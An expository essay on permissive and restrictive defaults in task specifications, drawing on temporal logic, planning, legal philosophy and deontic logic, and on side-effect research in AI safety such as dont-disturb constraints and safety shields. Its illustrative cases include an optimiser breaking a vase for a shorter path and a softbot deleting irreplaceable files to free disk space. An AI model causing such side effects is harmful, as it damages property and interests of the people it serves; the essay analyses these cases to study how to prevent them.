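# Permissive and Restrictive Defaults in Logical Task Specifications

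## What a specification says about the things it does not mention

A task specification describes what an agent, such as a robot, a computer program or a human contractor, must achieve and what it must avoid on the way. It usually consists of a goal ("the box is at point B") and some constraints ("the robot stays off the stairs"), and it never covers everything. An agent carrying a box through a room could affect a vase, a lamp, a carpet or any of a few hundred other things that the specification's author had no reason to think about. A default determines how to treat whatever the specification does not mention. Under a *permissive default*, the agent may do anything the specification does not forbid. Under a *restrictive default*, it may do only what the specification lists as permitted.

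The choice of default matters more because an optimiser, a procedure that searches for the behaviour with the best score on some objective, has no tendency to leave alone what its instructions omit. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a person wants a robot to move a box from A to B without breaking a vase in its path, but the objective covers only the box. A whole vase and a broken one therefore score the same, and if the route through the vase is one step shorter, the optimiser takes it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the general point that such an agent might cause major disruption for a tiny advantage on the task. It also gives a reason to expect side effects, meaning changes the agent causes that are not part of its task, to be bad on average. The surroundings may already reflect what people want, and a disturbance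 tends to move them away from that.

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, makes the stronger claim that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the rest to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that this is not obviously true. It is likely if the system is maximising something, since unusual values of the target tend to make other things unusual too, but a target that only has to reach some plausible value may leave the rest of the world fairly ordinary. The objection seems right but limited, because a system can break the vase just to take a slightly shorter path, without pushing anything to an extreme value.

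### The closure rule

The actions an agent could take, or the effects it could have, fall into three sets: the forbidden (F), the listed as permitted (P) and the unmentioned (U). Anything the goal requires belongs in P, since an order to bring the box to B permits the box to move. A *closure rule* is any rule that determines whether each item in U is allowed. The permissive default allows everything in P and U, while the restrictive default allows only what is in P.

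Either default makes one of the two lists redundant. Under the permissive default, removing an entry from P changes nothing, because the entry moves to U and stays allowed. Under the restrictive default, the same holds for F, whose removed entries stay forbidden. In practice, people therefore keep one list, either a *prohibition list* (also denylist or blacklist) with everything else allowed, or a *whitelist* (also allowlist) with everything else forbidden. The permissive default gives items in U only a weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition, whereas an explicit norm gives items in P a strong one.

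### Why a logical formula is permissive

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about how things unfold over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses a version in which a formula is true or false of a trace. A trace is a finite sequence of steps, each of which assigns true or false to every proposition in the vocabulary, such as "the box is at B", "the vase is whole" and "the carpet is dry". The formula "eventually the box is at B" is true of a trace if the box is at B at some step. Checking this involves only the proposition about the box, so the result is the same if the vase breaks between the first step and the second. A standard construction turns the formula into an automaton, a simple state machine, that accepts exactly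 the traces that satisfy the formula, including every trace in which the box reaches B and the vase breaks.

Strictly speaking, then, the formula leaves no trace undecided. What it leaves out is propositions, and on those its default is permissive unless an author adds something. For the vase, "always, the vase is whole" is enough. A general freeze needs a clause of this form for each unmentioned proposition p:

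□((p → ●p) ∧ (¬p → ●¬p))

The symbol □ means "at every step" and ● means "at the next step, if there is one", so the clause keeps p true if it starts true and false if it starts false. If the vocabulary has ten propositions and the task mentions two, the author writes eight such clauses. If a colleague then adds an eleventh proposition, the formula does not constrain it.

People who model business processes distinguish "closed" models, which forbid everything they do not specify, from "open" ones, which consist of constraints and allow everything else (*Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models*, 2015). Suppose a model prescribes the activities A, B, C in that order, and a worker does A, X, B, C. A closed reading counts X as a deviation. *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames* (Alman, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) argues for the open reading even of step-by-step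 models like this one. Under that reading, activities that the model does not contain are deleted from the record before it is checked. Deleting X leaves A, B, C, so the worker conformed.

Their reason is that open models can be combined. If a second model prescribes K and then L, the open reading of the pair accepts any interleaving of the two sequences. Under the closed reading, each model rejects the other's activities, so no record can satisfy both. Even the open reading doesn't settle how to treat an activity that none of the models contains. When one occurs, Alman and colleagues say that somebody should either decide whether it is implicitly allowed or forbidden, which amounts to adopting a closure rule late, or extend the models.

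### What the list is a list of

The three sets can contain different kinds of things. A list of permitted actions might include *drive*, *grip* and *push*. A program can easily enforce the list by checking each action against it before the robot moves. But the list limits effects only loosely, because pushing the box across open floor and pushing it into the vase are the same action.

A specification can list the features of the world that an agent may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh use this form in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. They hold that an agent people can trust to operate safely should change only the features its user has explicitly permitted. Enforcing such a list requires predicting what each action will do or comparing the world before and after.

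A list of particular changes is even finer than a list of features. It can permit the door to go from closed to open without permitting the reverse. With ten yes-or-no features, a list of features has up to ten entries, while a list of changes has up to twenty because each feature can change in two directions. The finer list lets an author specify more exactly what is acceptable, but it also has more entries that the author could get wrong.

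### A room with ten features

Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe the room completely:

- the box is at B
- the robot is on its dock
- the vase is whole
- the door is closed
- the window is shut
- the lamp is on
- the carpet is dry
- the plant is upright
- the drawer is shut
- the cat is indoors

At the start, the box is at A and the other nine answers are all yes. The specification requires the final state to have the box at B and the robot on its dock.

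Each of the other eight features can take either value, so the permissive reading accepts 2^8 = 256 final states. The vase is broken in 128 of them. Only one state has no side effects, and the optimiser will not favour it over the other 255 unless it is also the easiest to reach. The restrictive reading, which holds all eight features fixed, accepts only that state. Each feature the author whitelists doubles the number of accepted states, giving two with the door whitelisted, four with the door and the lamp, and 256 with all eight.

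The count of 256 follows from the usual definition of a goal in classical planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions from a description of the world. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen and McIlraith, sets out a common notation in which the goal is a set of facts and any state containing all of them is a goal state. A fact missing from a state's description counts as false, and a fact missing from an action's effects keeps its value, but a fact missing from the goal may end up true or false. A planner can therefore predict that the vase will break and still have no reason to avoid breaking it.

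In software engineering, a specification's *postcondition* is what must be true when the task is done, and its *frame condition* is what must stay unchanged. In practice, engineers often write the frame condition by naming the exceptions. Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei (2018), for example, define it as the part of a procedure's contract that specifies which part of the state the procedure may change. In the room example, the postcondition alone allows 256 states, and adding the frame condition "nothing else changes" leaves one.

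In an example from the tutorial for OpenJML, a tool that checks Java programs against their specifications, a program sets two counters to zero and calls a procedure whose postcondition is that the first counter goes up by one. OpenJML can prove that the first counter is now one, but not that the second is still zero, because the procedure's specification does not mention the second counter, even though the procedure never changes it. One could add a postcondition that the second counter keeps its old value, but nobody can do this for every variable in a large program, some of which the procedure cannot see. A one-line frame condition solves the problem by stating that the procedure may assign only to the first counter. Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, in *And nothing else*, trace the length and clumsiness of many formal specifications to the lack of a way to say that a procedure changes nothing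 unless its specification says so.

### Constraints and penalties

An author who has settled on a default can still enforce it strictly or at a price. A *hard constraint* removes the offending behaviour from consideration, whatever the agent would gain by it. A *penalty* leaves the behaviour available and subtracts something from its score. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the score at each step as

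r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world now deviates from some baseline state, and β sets how much a unit of deviation costs.

Their example of why one might want this is an omelette. A constraint against irreversible changes protects the eggs as well as the vase, so the agent can never cook, however large the reward. With made-up numbers, suppose the robot loses 1 point for every extra step, the way round the vase is 4 steps longer, and each broken vase or egg counts once as a deviation of 1, which loses β points. With β = 10, the robot goes round the vase, and a cook who gets 100 points for a three-egg omelette loses 30 and still makes it. With β = 3, the robot breaks the vase, because that loses 3 points and going round loses 4. With β = 40, breaking the eggs would lose 120 points, so the cook doesn't make the omelette. The penalty allows exceptions that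 the constraint rules out, but someone has to choose β, and the right value depends on the available rewards.

An author can use penalties with either default, by penalizing the changes on a prohibition list or every change missing from a whitelist. The timing of enforcement also varies. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) describes several ways to connect a temporal logic formula to a learning agent, including a check after training, a reward at the end of an episode, and a monitor that restricts the agent's actions. Of these, only the monitor can stop the robot before it reaches the vase. The reward can teach the robot to avoid the vase in later episodes, and the final check can only reject what it has learned.

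### Forgotten prohibitions and forgotten permissions

Specification writers forget things under both defaults, with different results. Under a permissive default, a forgotten prohibition allows harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes the typical case as one in which designers leave out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to be important. The box task leaves the vase unprotected by oversight rather than by choice, and under the permissive default the robot is allowed to break it.

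A forgotten permission blocks useful work or makes the whole task impossible. Suppose B lies in an alcove behind the door, and the robot can open the door but cannot close it. Every successful plan then leaves the door open. Klassen and McIlraith call this a necessary side effect because it occurs in every plan that reaches the goal, unlike a discretionary one such as the broken vase. The frozen reading still accepts exactly one final state, which the robot cannot reach. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent with this problem. It has no plan that uses only side effects it knows to be safe, so it has to ask the user about others until it finds a safe plan or proves that there is none.

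If the robot could close the door behind it, a freeze on the final state would cause no problem, but a freeze on every step would still keep the robot out of the alcove. The stricter freeze can, however, catch problems that a freeze on the final state misses. Klassen and McIlraith mention a shopper who leaves the front door open for the whole trip to the store and locks it again on returning. Comparing the house before and after the trip would not reveal that the door had been left open.

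Under a restrictive default, a robot with no permission to open doors stops at a closed one, which usually gives its owner a chance to notice the omission and add the permission. Under a permissive default, the owner tends to discover a missing prohibition only after the robot has done damage, such as breaking a vase. This favours the restrictive default where harm is hard to undo, but not in every case, because inaction can also do damage. For example, a robot with no permission to touch taps would leave one running and let the room flood.

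*Rigidity* means blocking acceptable behaviour only because nobody listed it. It is a permanent drawback of whitelists, and it grows with the number of harmless behaviours the author would have approved but did not list.

A list is *brittle* if it works in one setting but fails when the setting, the task or the vocabulary changes slightly. Leike and colleagues call the attempt to write down every safety constraint "labor-intensive and brittle", and they have prohibitions in mind. A list that protects a vase does not help in the next room, where the fragile object is a glass lamp. Whitelists are brittle too. Permission to wet the carpet may be sensible if the carpet is a rubber mat but lead to expensive damage if it is silk. A whitelist written for moving boxes will also stop a robot from watering the plant, because moving boxes requires no change to the soil and so the list does not permit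 one.

Neither default can distinguish between states that the vocabulary describes identically. Klassen and McIlraith point out that if a goal does not mention the vase, the language may have no way to represent whether the vase is broken. If "the vase is whole" is removed from the ten features, the room with the vase on its stand and the room with the vase in pieces become the same state, so even a specification that freezes every remaining feature accepts both.

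## The closure rule in law and deontic logic

The permissive default is much older in law than in computing. Its legal form is the maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. Logicians often call this the deontic closure principle, after deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Lawyers usually apply the maxim to private citizens and its opposite to public authorities, which may do only what the law empowers them to do. For example, if no law mentions walking a dog at midnight, a citizen may do it, but a council may not tax people for doing it unless a law empowers the council to.

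The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio held that every specific norm comes with a general one that settles whatever the specific norm leaves out. Barbosa and Schang (2024), in *Legal Gaps and their Logical Forms*, illustrate this with a sign in a lift. If the only rule is a sign that prohibits smoking, everything else, such as whistling, is permitted. If the only rule is a sign that permits smoking, the same reasoning prohibits everything else. Barbosa and Schang object that one permission then generates infinitely many prohibitions. Read this way, the sign would forbid passengers to stand in the lift. Whoever put it up assumed that most things were already allowed, and the sign makes no sense as a complete whitelist.

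The Polish philosopher Jan Woleński stated the two closure rules separately, associating "if something is not prohibited, it is permitted" with common law and "if something is not permitted, it is prohibited" with civil law. These labels are only loosely accurate, since Argentina is a civil-law country and Article 19 of its constitution explicitly permits everything not expressly prohibited, as Navarro (2024) notes in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*.

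Woleński also noticed that standard deontic logic cannot tell the two rules apart. Write Fp for "p is forbidden" and Pp for "p is permitted". The permissive rule is then

¬Fp → Pp

and the restrictive rule is

¬Pp → Fp

The rules "whatever is not forbidden is permitted" and "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" are contrapositives, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. They differ only if "not permitted" means that no norm permits the act, and "not forbidden" means that no norm forbids it. An act that no norm mentions then satisfies both conditions, so it is permitted under the first rule and forbidden under the second. Woleński used "permitted" in this explicit sense for institutions, which have only the competences that some norm grants them.

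### Closure under logical consequence

"Deontic closure" also refers to a different idea, that obligations are closed under logical consequence. This means that whenever a is obligatory and a implies b, b is obligatory too. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, discuss an example from Lou Goble in which the law bans camping on public streets at any time. Someone who camped on a Thursday night could hardly argue in defense that the law has no specific rule about Thursdays. John Broome replies that the camper has broken the general ban, and that there need not be a separate ban for Thursdays.

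Governatori and Mullins agree with Broome. If a second norm permits camping on Tuesdays, strict closure would still derive a Tuesday ban from the general one, contradicting the permission. They suggest that legal systems probably use a defeasible version of closure, in which the general ban extends to each day of the week unless a more specific norm exempts that day.

Closure under consequence determines what a written norm covers, while a closure rule applies to whatever the written norms do not cover. If a robot's instructions forbid breaking anything, it logically follows that the robot may not break the vase. That instruction does not determine whether the robot may wet the carpet, so the answer depends on the closure rule.

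### Weak and strong permission

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished weak from strong permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). Let N be a set of norms, and let N ⊢ Fp mean that a prohibition of p follows from N. Then:

- p is weakly permitted if N ⊬ Fp (no prohibition of p follows)
- p is strongly permitted if N ⊢ Pp (a permission of p follows)

Bulygin (2002), in *El silencio del derecho*, uses a thought experiment to distinguish weak from strong permission. If a legal system has no norm about an act, the act is only weakly permitted, and adding a prohibition makes it forbidden while leaving the system consistent. If the system contains a norm permitting the act, the act is strongly permitted, and adding the same prohibition creates a conflict.

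The names "strong" and "weak" are slightly misleading, because in logic a stronger statement normally implies a weaker one, but strong permission implies weak permission only if the norms are consistent. A system that both permits and forbids p contains a strong permission without a weak one, which is why Bulygin came to prefer "positive" and "negative". Conversely, weak permission implies strong permission only if the system is complete, with no act left unregulated. Navarro credits the Argentine logician Carlos Alchourrón with first showing that the two coincide when a system is both consistent and complete.

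David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre gave the distinction a form that a program can compute. In their input/output logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), which means that if a is the case, x ought to be. Given a set G of such pairs and a situation a, the logic computes a set of outputs, out(G, a), containing everything that ought to be the case. A state of affairs x is *negatively permitted* in situation a if

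¬x ∉ out(G, a)

Positive permission requires a second list, which contains the explicit permissions. In the "static" version, x is permitted if it follows from the obligations together with one entry from that list. Entries are used one at a time because permissions need not be compatible. For example, a driver may be permitted to turn left and permitted to turn right, but cannot do both. In the "dynamic" version, x is permitted if forbidding it would also forbid something explicitly permitted, given the existing obligations. This definition is close to Bulygin's thought experiment.

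*Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, by Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, extends these definitions across sixteen input/output logics. It also treats a strong permission as an explicit exception, so that something is obligatory if it follows from the norms and no strong permission to the contrary exists. The park example in Ogleznev's *Interdefinability of Deontic Modalities in Non-Closed Normative Systems* (2025), where vehicles are banned but ambulances are admitted, works this way. A list of permissions is therefore not always redundant under a permissive default. Deleting "ambulances may enter" would keep ambulances out of a park that bans vehicles, although it would change nothing in a park without the ban.

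### Alchourrón and Bulygin's dilemma

In *Normative Systems* (1971), Alchourrón and Bulygin asked what the maxim means. Their version, which Spector (2013) quotes in *La clausura interna de los sistemas normativos*, is that for every system, act and case, if the system does not prohibit the act in that case, the act is permitted in that case. "Not prohibited" means throughout that no prohibition follows from the system. "Permitted" can mean weak or strong permission.

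With weak permission, the maxim becomes

if N ⊬ Fp, then N ⊬ Fp

This is true of every set of norms, including an empty one, because both halves are the same statement. It cannot settle a case, since it only repeats that no prohibition exists.

With strong permission, it becomes

if N ⊬ Fp, then N ⊢ Pp

This is informative but may be false, since it fails for any system with an act that no norm forbids or permits. Ogleznev's example of such a gap is a legal system with no norm on using artificial intelligence to decide court cases. Neither a prohibition nor a permission follows from that system.

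So the maxim is either empty or a claim that has to be checked against each system's norms. An authority can make the informative version true by enacting a closure rule, a further norm that permits everything the other norms do not forbid. Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguished this rule from the maxim because the rule is a norm, while the maxim only describes norms. Spector's example is the principle *nullum crimen, nulla poena* (no crime and no punishment without a law), which liberal constitutions contain.

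The same dilemma applies to the restrictive default. "Whatever is not permitted is forbidden" is trivial if "forbidden" only means that no norm permits the act. If "forbidden" means that some norm forbids the act, the principle is false wherever there is a gap, unless an author has added a rule that forbids everything not explicitly permitted.

The temporal logic formula about the box is permissive only in the weak sense. Its author did not rule out a broken vase, but did not necessarily consider the vase and decide that the robot could break it. Adding "never break the vase" later would not contradict the formula.

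### Whether a legal system closes itself

Several legal philosophers have nevertheless held that legal systems have no such gaps and need no enacted rule to close them. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen argued in *Pure Theory of Law* that a court can always decide a case under existing law. If no norm obliges the defendant to do what the plaintiff demands, the defendant is legally free not to do it, and the court dismisses the claim. Verenich, in *The Gaps in Legal Systems*, classifies legal systems as closed or open according to whether they endorse the maxim.

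Joseph Raz defended a view close to Kelsen's in "Legal Reasons, Sources and Gaps" (1979). He accepted that vague terms and unresolved conflicts between norms leave gaps, but denied that the mere absence of a norm does. His argument, as Navarro reconstructs it, uses two statements:

- LRp: the law provides a conclusive reason to do p
- L¬Rp: according to the law, there is no conclusive reason to do p

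A gap would be a case in which neither is true:

¬LRp ∧ ¬L¬Rp

Raz also held that the law's failure to provide a conclusive reason amounts to there being, legally, no such reason:

¬LRp ↔ L¬Rp

Substituting the right side of this equivalence for the first half of the gap gives

L¬Rp ∧ ¬L¬Rp

which is a contradiction, so there can be no such gaps. Since Raz defined a "conclusive permission" to omit p as the absence of a conclusive reason to do p, the equivalence is also his version of the closure rule. He described closure rules as "analytic truths rather than positive legal rules", so no legislature has to enact them.

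Bulygin objects that this proof removes gaps by definition. Substituting Raz's definition of "permitted" turns his closure rule into "what is not prohibited is not prohibited". Bulygin compares this to learning about the weather from the sentence "it is not true that it is raining if and only if it is not raining". Raz's terms also cannot express the difference between a system with no norm on an act and one that has a norm permitting it, because the act is conclusively permitted in both.

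Raz concluded from his rule that if one party claims a right to a service from another, and no law grants such a right, the judge should decide for the other party. Navarro replies that a judge's duty to reject the claim must come from an enacted or customary norm, not from the meaning of "permitted". Such norms are common in criminal law but not in every branch of law. In a civil dispute over damages, recognizing one party's right means ruling against the other, and Arend Soeteman saw no reason to make judges refuse compensation for every harm that no law had specifically forbidden in advance. *Varieties of permission and judicial discretion* describes a later proposal by Ruiz Manero to replace the contrast between strong and weak permission with one between protected and unprotected permission.

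Spector defends Raz by separating two kinds of statement. For Bulygin, a legal statement describes which norms a system contains. For Raz, it is a premise in someone's reasoning about what to do. At that practical level, Spector argues, the closure rule is a theorem of von Wright's deontic logic:

Op ∨ P¬p

Either p is obligatory or omitting p is permitted. On this reading, Raz does not confuse the absence of a norm with a norm, because he is not describing what a system contains.

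This is a fair account of what Raz was doing. A person who wonders whether she must pay a fee does get an answer if she learns that nothing obliges her to. But the theorem does not help to choose a default. Applied to not doing p, it implies that every act is either forbidden or permitted, which holds for both a city council with a short list of powers and a citizen with a short list of prohibitions. It does not determine whether an unmentioned act is forbidden or permitted. That depends on which closure rule somebody adopted, so the relevant question is Bulygin's, about the contents of the system.

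### A tax duty that depends on the kind of permission

If all a program had to do was decide whether an act is allowed, it could often ignore the difference between weak and strong permission. But legal rules also attach further duties to permissions. Governatori and Mullins give an example with three tax provisions:

1. Anyone who lives in Italy for more than 183 consecutive days in a 12-month period must pay Italian tax on their worldwide income.
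2. A citizen of a country that has a mutual tax treaty with Italy is exempt, provided they keep their fiscal residence in that country.
3. Anyone who is exempt for a reason not listed in provision 2, and chooses not to pay, must declare the countries where they do pay.

Suppose Anna, a citizen of a treaty country with her fiscal residence there, lives in Italy for 200 consecutive days. Provision 1 would require her to pay, but provision 2 exempts her, so she has a strong permission not to pay. Bruno comes from a country without a treaty and stays for 100 days. Provision 1 does not apply to him, and no norm exempts him. His permission not to pay is therefore weak, so provision 3 requires him to make a declaration.

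A program that records only "need not pay" has the same entry for Anna and Bruno, so it will either require a declaration from Anna, who does not owe one, or fail to require one from Bruno, who does. To get both cases right, it has to record where each permission came from.

The two permissions also respond differently to new information. If Bruno extends his stay past 183 days, provision 1 starts to apply and his permission disappears, although nobody has repealed anything. The program had inferred the permission from its failure to find an obligation, so the inference depended on how complete the program's information was. If a clerk forgets to enter provision 1 into the database, the program will conclude that everyone is free not to pay. If the clerk forgets provision 2 instead, the program will conclude that Anna owes the tax.

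### When norms conflict

When norms conflict, it is unclear whether weak permission covers every case that strong permission and prohibition do not. If one norm requires a and another forbids it, and nothing ranks the two, a cautious reasoner derives neither the obligation nor the prohibition. One could then conclude that both a and its omission are weakly permitted, that neither is permitted, or that there is a gap. Governatori and Mullins favour the first conclusion, arguing that real legal systems have ways of resolving conflicts and that a judge who has to decide whether a further duty follows from the permission cannot decline to rule.

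*Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024) illustrates the problem with the Sea Watch 3, an NGO rescue ship. In 2019 the Italian government banned the ship from rescuing migrants in certain waters, while maritime law required nearby vessels to assist a boat in distress. Under a third rule in the example, any vessel that is permitted not to assist must alert the authorities and keep clear of the rescue area. Suppose the ship alerts the authorities but stays. If the conflict produces a weak permission not to assist, the ship has broken a duty to leave. If the conflict produces no permission, the third rule never applies and the ship has done nothing wrong by staying. In the real case, an Italian court decided that maritime law prevailed over the ban.

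Governatori then shows that common methods for computing conclusions from rules cannot produce the weak permission. His setting is logic programming, in which a program consists of if-then rules and "not" means that the program fails to derive something. The rule for weak permission is

perm_w(p) ← not obl(¬p)

which makes p weakly permitted if the program cannot derive an obligation to refrain from p. A program with two flatly opposed obligations would have no consistent interpretation, so each has to hold unless the other does:

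obl(p) ← not obl(¬p)

obl(¬p) ← not obl(p)

What follows from these rules depends on the semantics, which defines what counts as a conclusion of a program. The well-founded semantics can leave statements undefined. Each obligation here depends on the failure of the other, so both remain undefined, along with the weak permissions that depend on them. The stable semantics uses complete, self-consistent interpretations, and these rules have two. In one, p is obligatory and weakly permitted, and in the other, ¬p is. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in both, so it accepts neither weak permission. Governatori proves that no program with a conflict of this form yields either permission under these semantics, and obtains the same result for a related family of methods based on structured argumentation.

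A standard rule engine therefore can't produce the legal answer that Governatori and Mullins recommend unless someone extends it. The wording of a default also matters when instructions conflict. Suppose a robot is told to keep the door open for ventilation and to keep it closed for warmth. A controller that acts whenever the program derives no prohibition could either open or close the door, while one that acts only when the program derives a permission would do neither. Without a conflict, the two controllers would behave identically, because the program derives a weak permission exactly where it derives no prohibition.

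### How far a listed permission reaches

A restrictive default avoids some of these difficulties by relying on strong permissions, but an author still has to know what each listed permission covers. People tend to extend permissions by analogy. In Bobbio's account, a second general norm extends a specific one to similar acts, so Barbosa and Schang read a sign that permits cigarettes in a lift as also permitting pipes and cigars. Logic does not settle how similar the acts must be, which remains a matter of judgment. There is also a logical difficulty that arises even when every word in the listed permission is clear.

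Von Wright observed that someone who says "you may work or relax" normally gives permission to work and also permission to relax, and leaves the choice to the listener. Logicians call this *free choice permission* and write it as

P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq)

It is a natural reading, but combined with ordinary logic it has an absurd result, the *permission explosion*. Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?*, derive it in four steps:

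1. p → (p ∨ q)
2. Pp → P(p ∨ q)
3. Pp → (Pp ∧ Pq)
4. Pp → Pq

Let p be "the robot moves the box" and q "the robot breaks the vase". Step 1 is true because anything that makes p true also makes "p or q" true. Step 2 assumes that permissions, like Goble's camping ban, are closed under logical consequence, so permission to move the box gives permission to move the box or break the vase. Step 3 applies free choice, and step 4 keeps only the permission to break the vase. So if the robot may move the box, it may break the vase. Since q could be anything, a single permission makes everything permitted, and then nothing can be obligatory.

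Governatori and Rotolo block the derivation at step 2 by giving up closure under consequence for permissions. They keep a weaker principle that allows replacing a statement with a logically equivalent one. If free choice applies without restriction, even this principle can make a whitelist permit unwanted actions. Suppose the whitelist permits "the robot moves the box". This is equivalent to "the robot moves the box and breaks the vase, or moves the box and does not break the vase". Free choice then permits each half, including moving the box and breaking the vase.

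They also restrict free choice itself, partly because of cases like a dinner at which guests may eat or talk but may not talk while eating. With unrestricted free choice, a guest who starts eating is both permitted and forbidden to talk. Writing O for obligation and P_s and P_w for strong and weak permission, they replace free choice with two rules:

(P_s(p ∨ q) ∧ O¬p) → P_s q

(P_s(p ∨ q) ∧ P_w p ∧ P_w q) → (P_s p ∧ P_s q)

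If one option is forbidden, only the other becomes strongly permitted. If neither is forbidden, both become strongly permitted. At the dinner, a guest who is eating has permission to eat but no permission to talk.

In the box example, the first rule gives the right answer if the specification forbids moving the box in a way that breaks the vase, because the robot then has permission only to move it without breaking the vase. Without that prohibition, both ways of moving the box are weakly permitted, and the second rule makes both strongly permitted. The author wrote a whitelist to get a restrictive default, but the default is permissive within the entry "may move the box".

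One could drop free choice and use the standard definition, on which p is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. "The robot may move the box" then means roughly that at least one way of moving it is acceptable. This avoids permitting the broken vase but gives the robot too little information. In the room with ten features, "the robot may take the box to B and return to its dock" covers 256 final states. Unrestricted free choice permits all of them, while under the standard definition the robot knows only that at least one is permitted, not which.

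It is also unclear how often a permission applies. In many deontic logics with free choice, a patient's permission to eat one cookie implies permission to eat several, and Governatori and Rotolo leave a full treatment of this problem to other work. Similarly, a whitelist entry such as "may open the door" could allow the robot to open the door once to fetch the box, or every few minutes through a winter night.

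## Planners and learning agents given only prohibitions

An author who writes only prohibitions does not have to work out what each permission covers, because anything not prohibited is weakly permitted. Researchers have built planners and learning agents on this principle since at least 1994, and these systems are the best argument for the permissive default.

### Dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how an agent could carry out orders without harming the people who gave them. In one example, a user tells a "softbot", or software robot, to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had copied to tape.

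Their remedy is a standing constraint called *dont-disturb*, which takes a logical sentence and forbids the agent to make it false. For the documents, the constraint is

dont-disturb(written-to-tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The variable f stands for any file, so one line protects the whole disk. The softbot may delete a file that is on tape, but not one that exists only on the disk. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every action j and every way θ of filling in the variables,

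if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

where ⊨ means that the sentence on the right is true in the state on the left. Only sentences that were true at the start count, so the agent has no duty to repair what was already wrong. This also means that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint and computes the condition under which the effect would violate it. Deleting *paper.tex*, for example, violates the constraint above if *paper.tex* is not on tape. The planner then has four possible responses:

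- **disavow**: the effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new harm
- **confront**: the effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner makes sure that the condition is false
- **evade**: the planner adds steps so that the effect no longer violates the constraint
- **refuse**: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal

Disavowing fails for *paper.tex* because the file exists at the start, and confronting fails because deletion always removes it. The planner can still copy the file to tape before deleting it, or free the space another way. If no plan satisfies the constraints, the agent has to refuse the order.

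A second constraint, *restore*, is weaker. It applies only at the end of the plan, and it gives way to the goal. A softbot that searches old mail has to uncompress the files it reads, and restore(compressed(f)) makes it compress them again afterwards. With G for the goal and Wₙ for the final state, the definition is

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then (Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ)

The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal and then adds clean-up steps, abandoning any it cannot achieve. If two actions would reach the goal and one of them makes a mess that nothing can clean up, the planner may choose the messy one in the first phase, and it does not revisit that choice in the second. Weld and Etzioni did not meet this problem in the cases they examined, where most actions were easy to reverse.

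The same language can express a freeze, which keeps a property P exactly as it was for every object x, by pairing dont-disturb(P(x)) with dont-disturb(¬P(x)). (Weld and Etzioni write this as one constraint on P(x) ∧ ¬P(x), but that sentence is never true, so by their own definition it would forbid nothing.) They do not argue directly against freezing every property, but their examples suggest why they would object. A freeze on every step would stop the softbot from uncompressing the mail, which is why they call dont-disturb sometimes "too strong" and introduce restore. A freeze on the final state would still rule out tasks that use something up, such as their example of making an omelette. They suggest telling the agent to use as little as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan. With a list of prohibitions, the planner can stop at the first plan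 that reaches the goal and violates none of them.

Both constraints apply only to the agent's own actions. Weld and Etzioni considered having the agent also prevent or clean up violations by its users, but expected users to find this "extremely annoying". For instance, the agent might tidy up while somebody was still working.

### Shields

Weld and Etzioni assume that their planning agent knows the initial state completely, that every action has predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has none of these advantages. It learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some of the errors may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addresses this danger with a *shield*, a program that blocks unsafe actions during and after training.

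Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and between 0 and 1 litres flow out at all times. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows how, so the learner has to find an economical way of operating the valve. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. In the notation used earlier for the box, the specification is

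□(level > 0) ∧ □(level < 100)

∧ □((open ∧ ●close) → (●●close ∧ ●●●close))

∧ □((close ∧ ●open) → (●●open ∧ ●●●open))

This is a *safety* formula, meaning that any violation occurs at a definite moment and nothing later can undo it. To apply it, the shield also needs an *abstraction*, a rough model of how the environment can behave. The model may include behaviour that never occurs in the real tank, but it must include all behaviour that does.

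A program combines the formula and the abstraction into a game between the environment and the agent. Each state of the game records the water level and how long ago the valve last moved. In every round, the environment chooses what the agent observes and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the formula is ever violated, unless the environment has first done something that the abstraction rules out. The *winning region* W contains the states from which the agent can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. One can compute it by starting with all the safe states and repeatedly deleting any from which the environment can force the agent out of the set. In state g, after observation l, the shield allows the actions

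{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

where δ gives the next state of the game.

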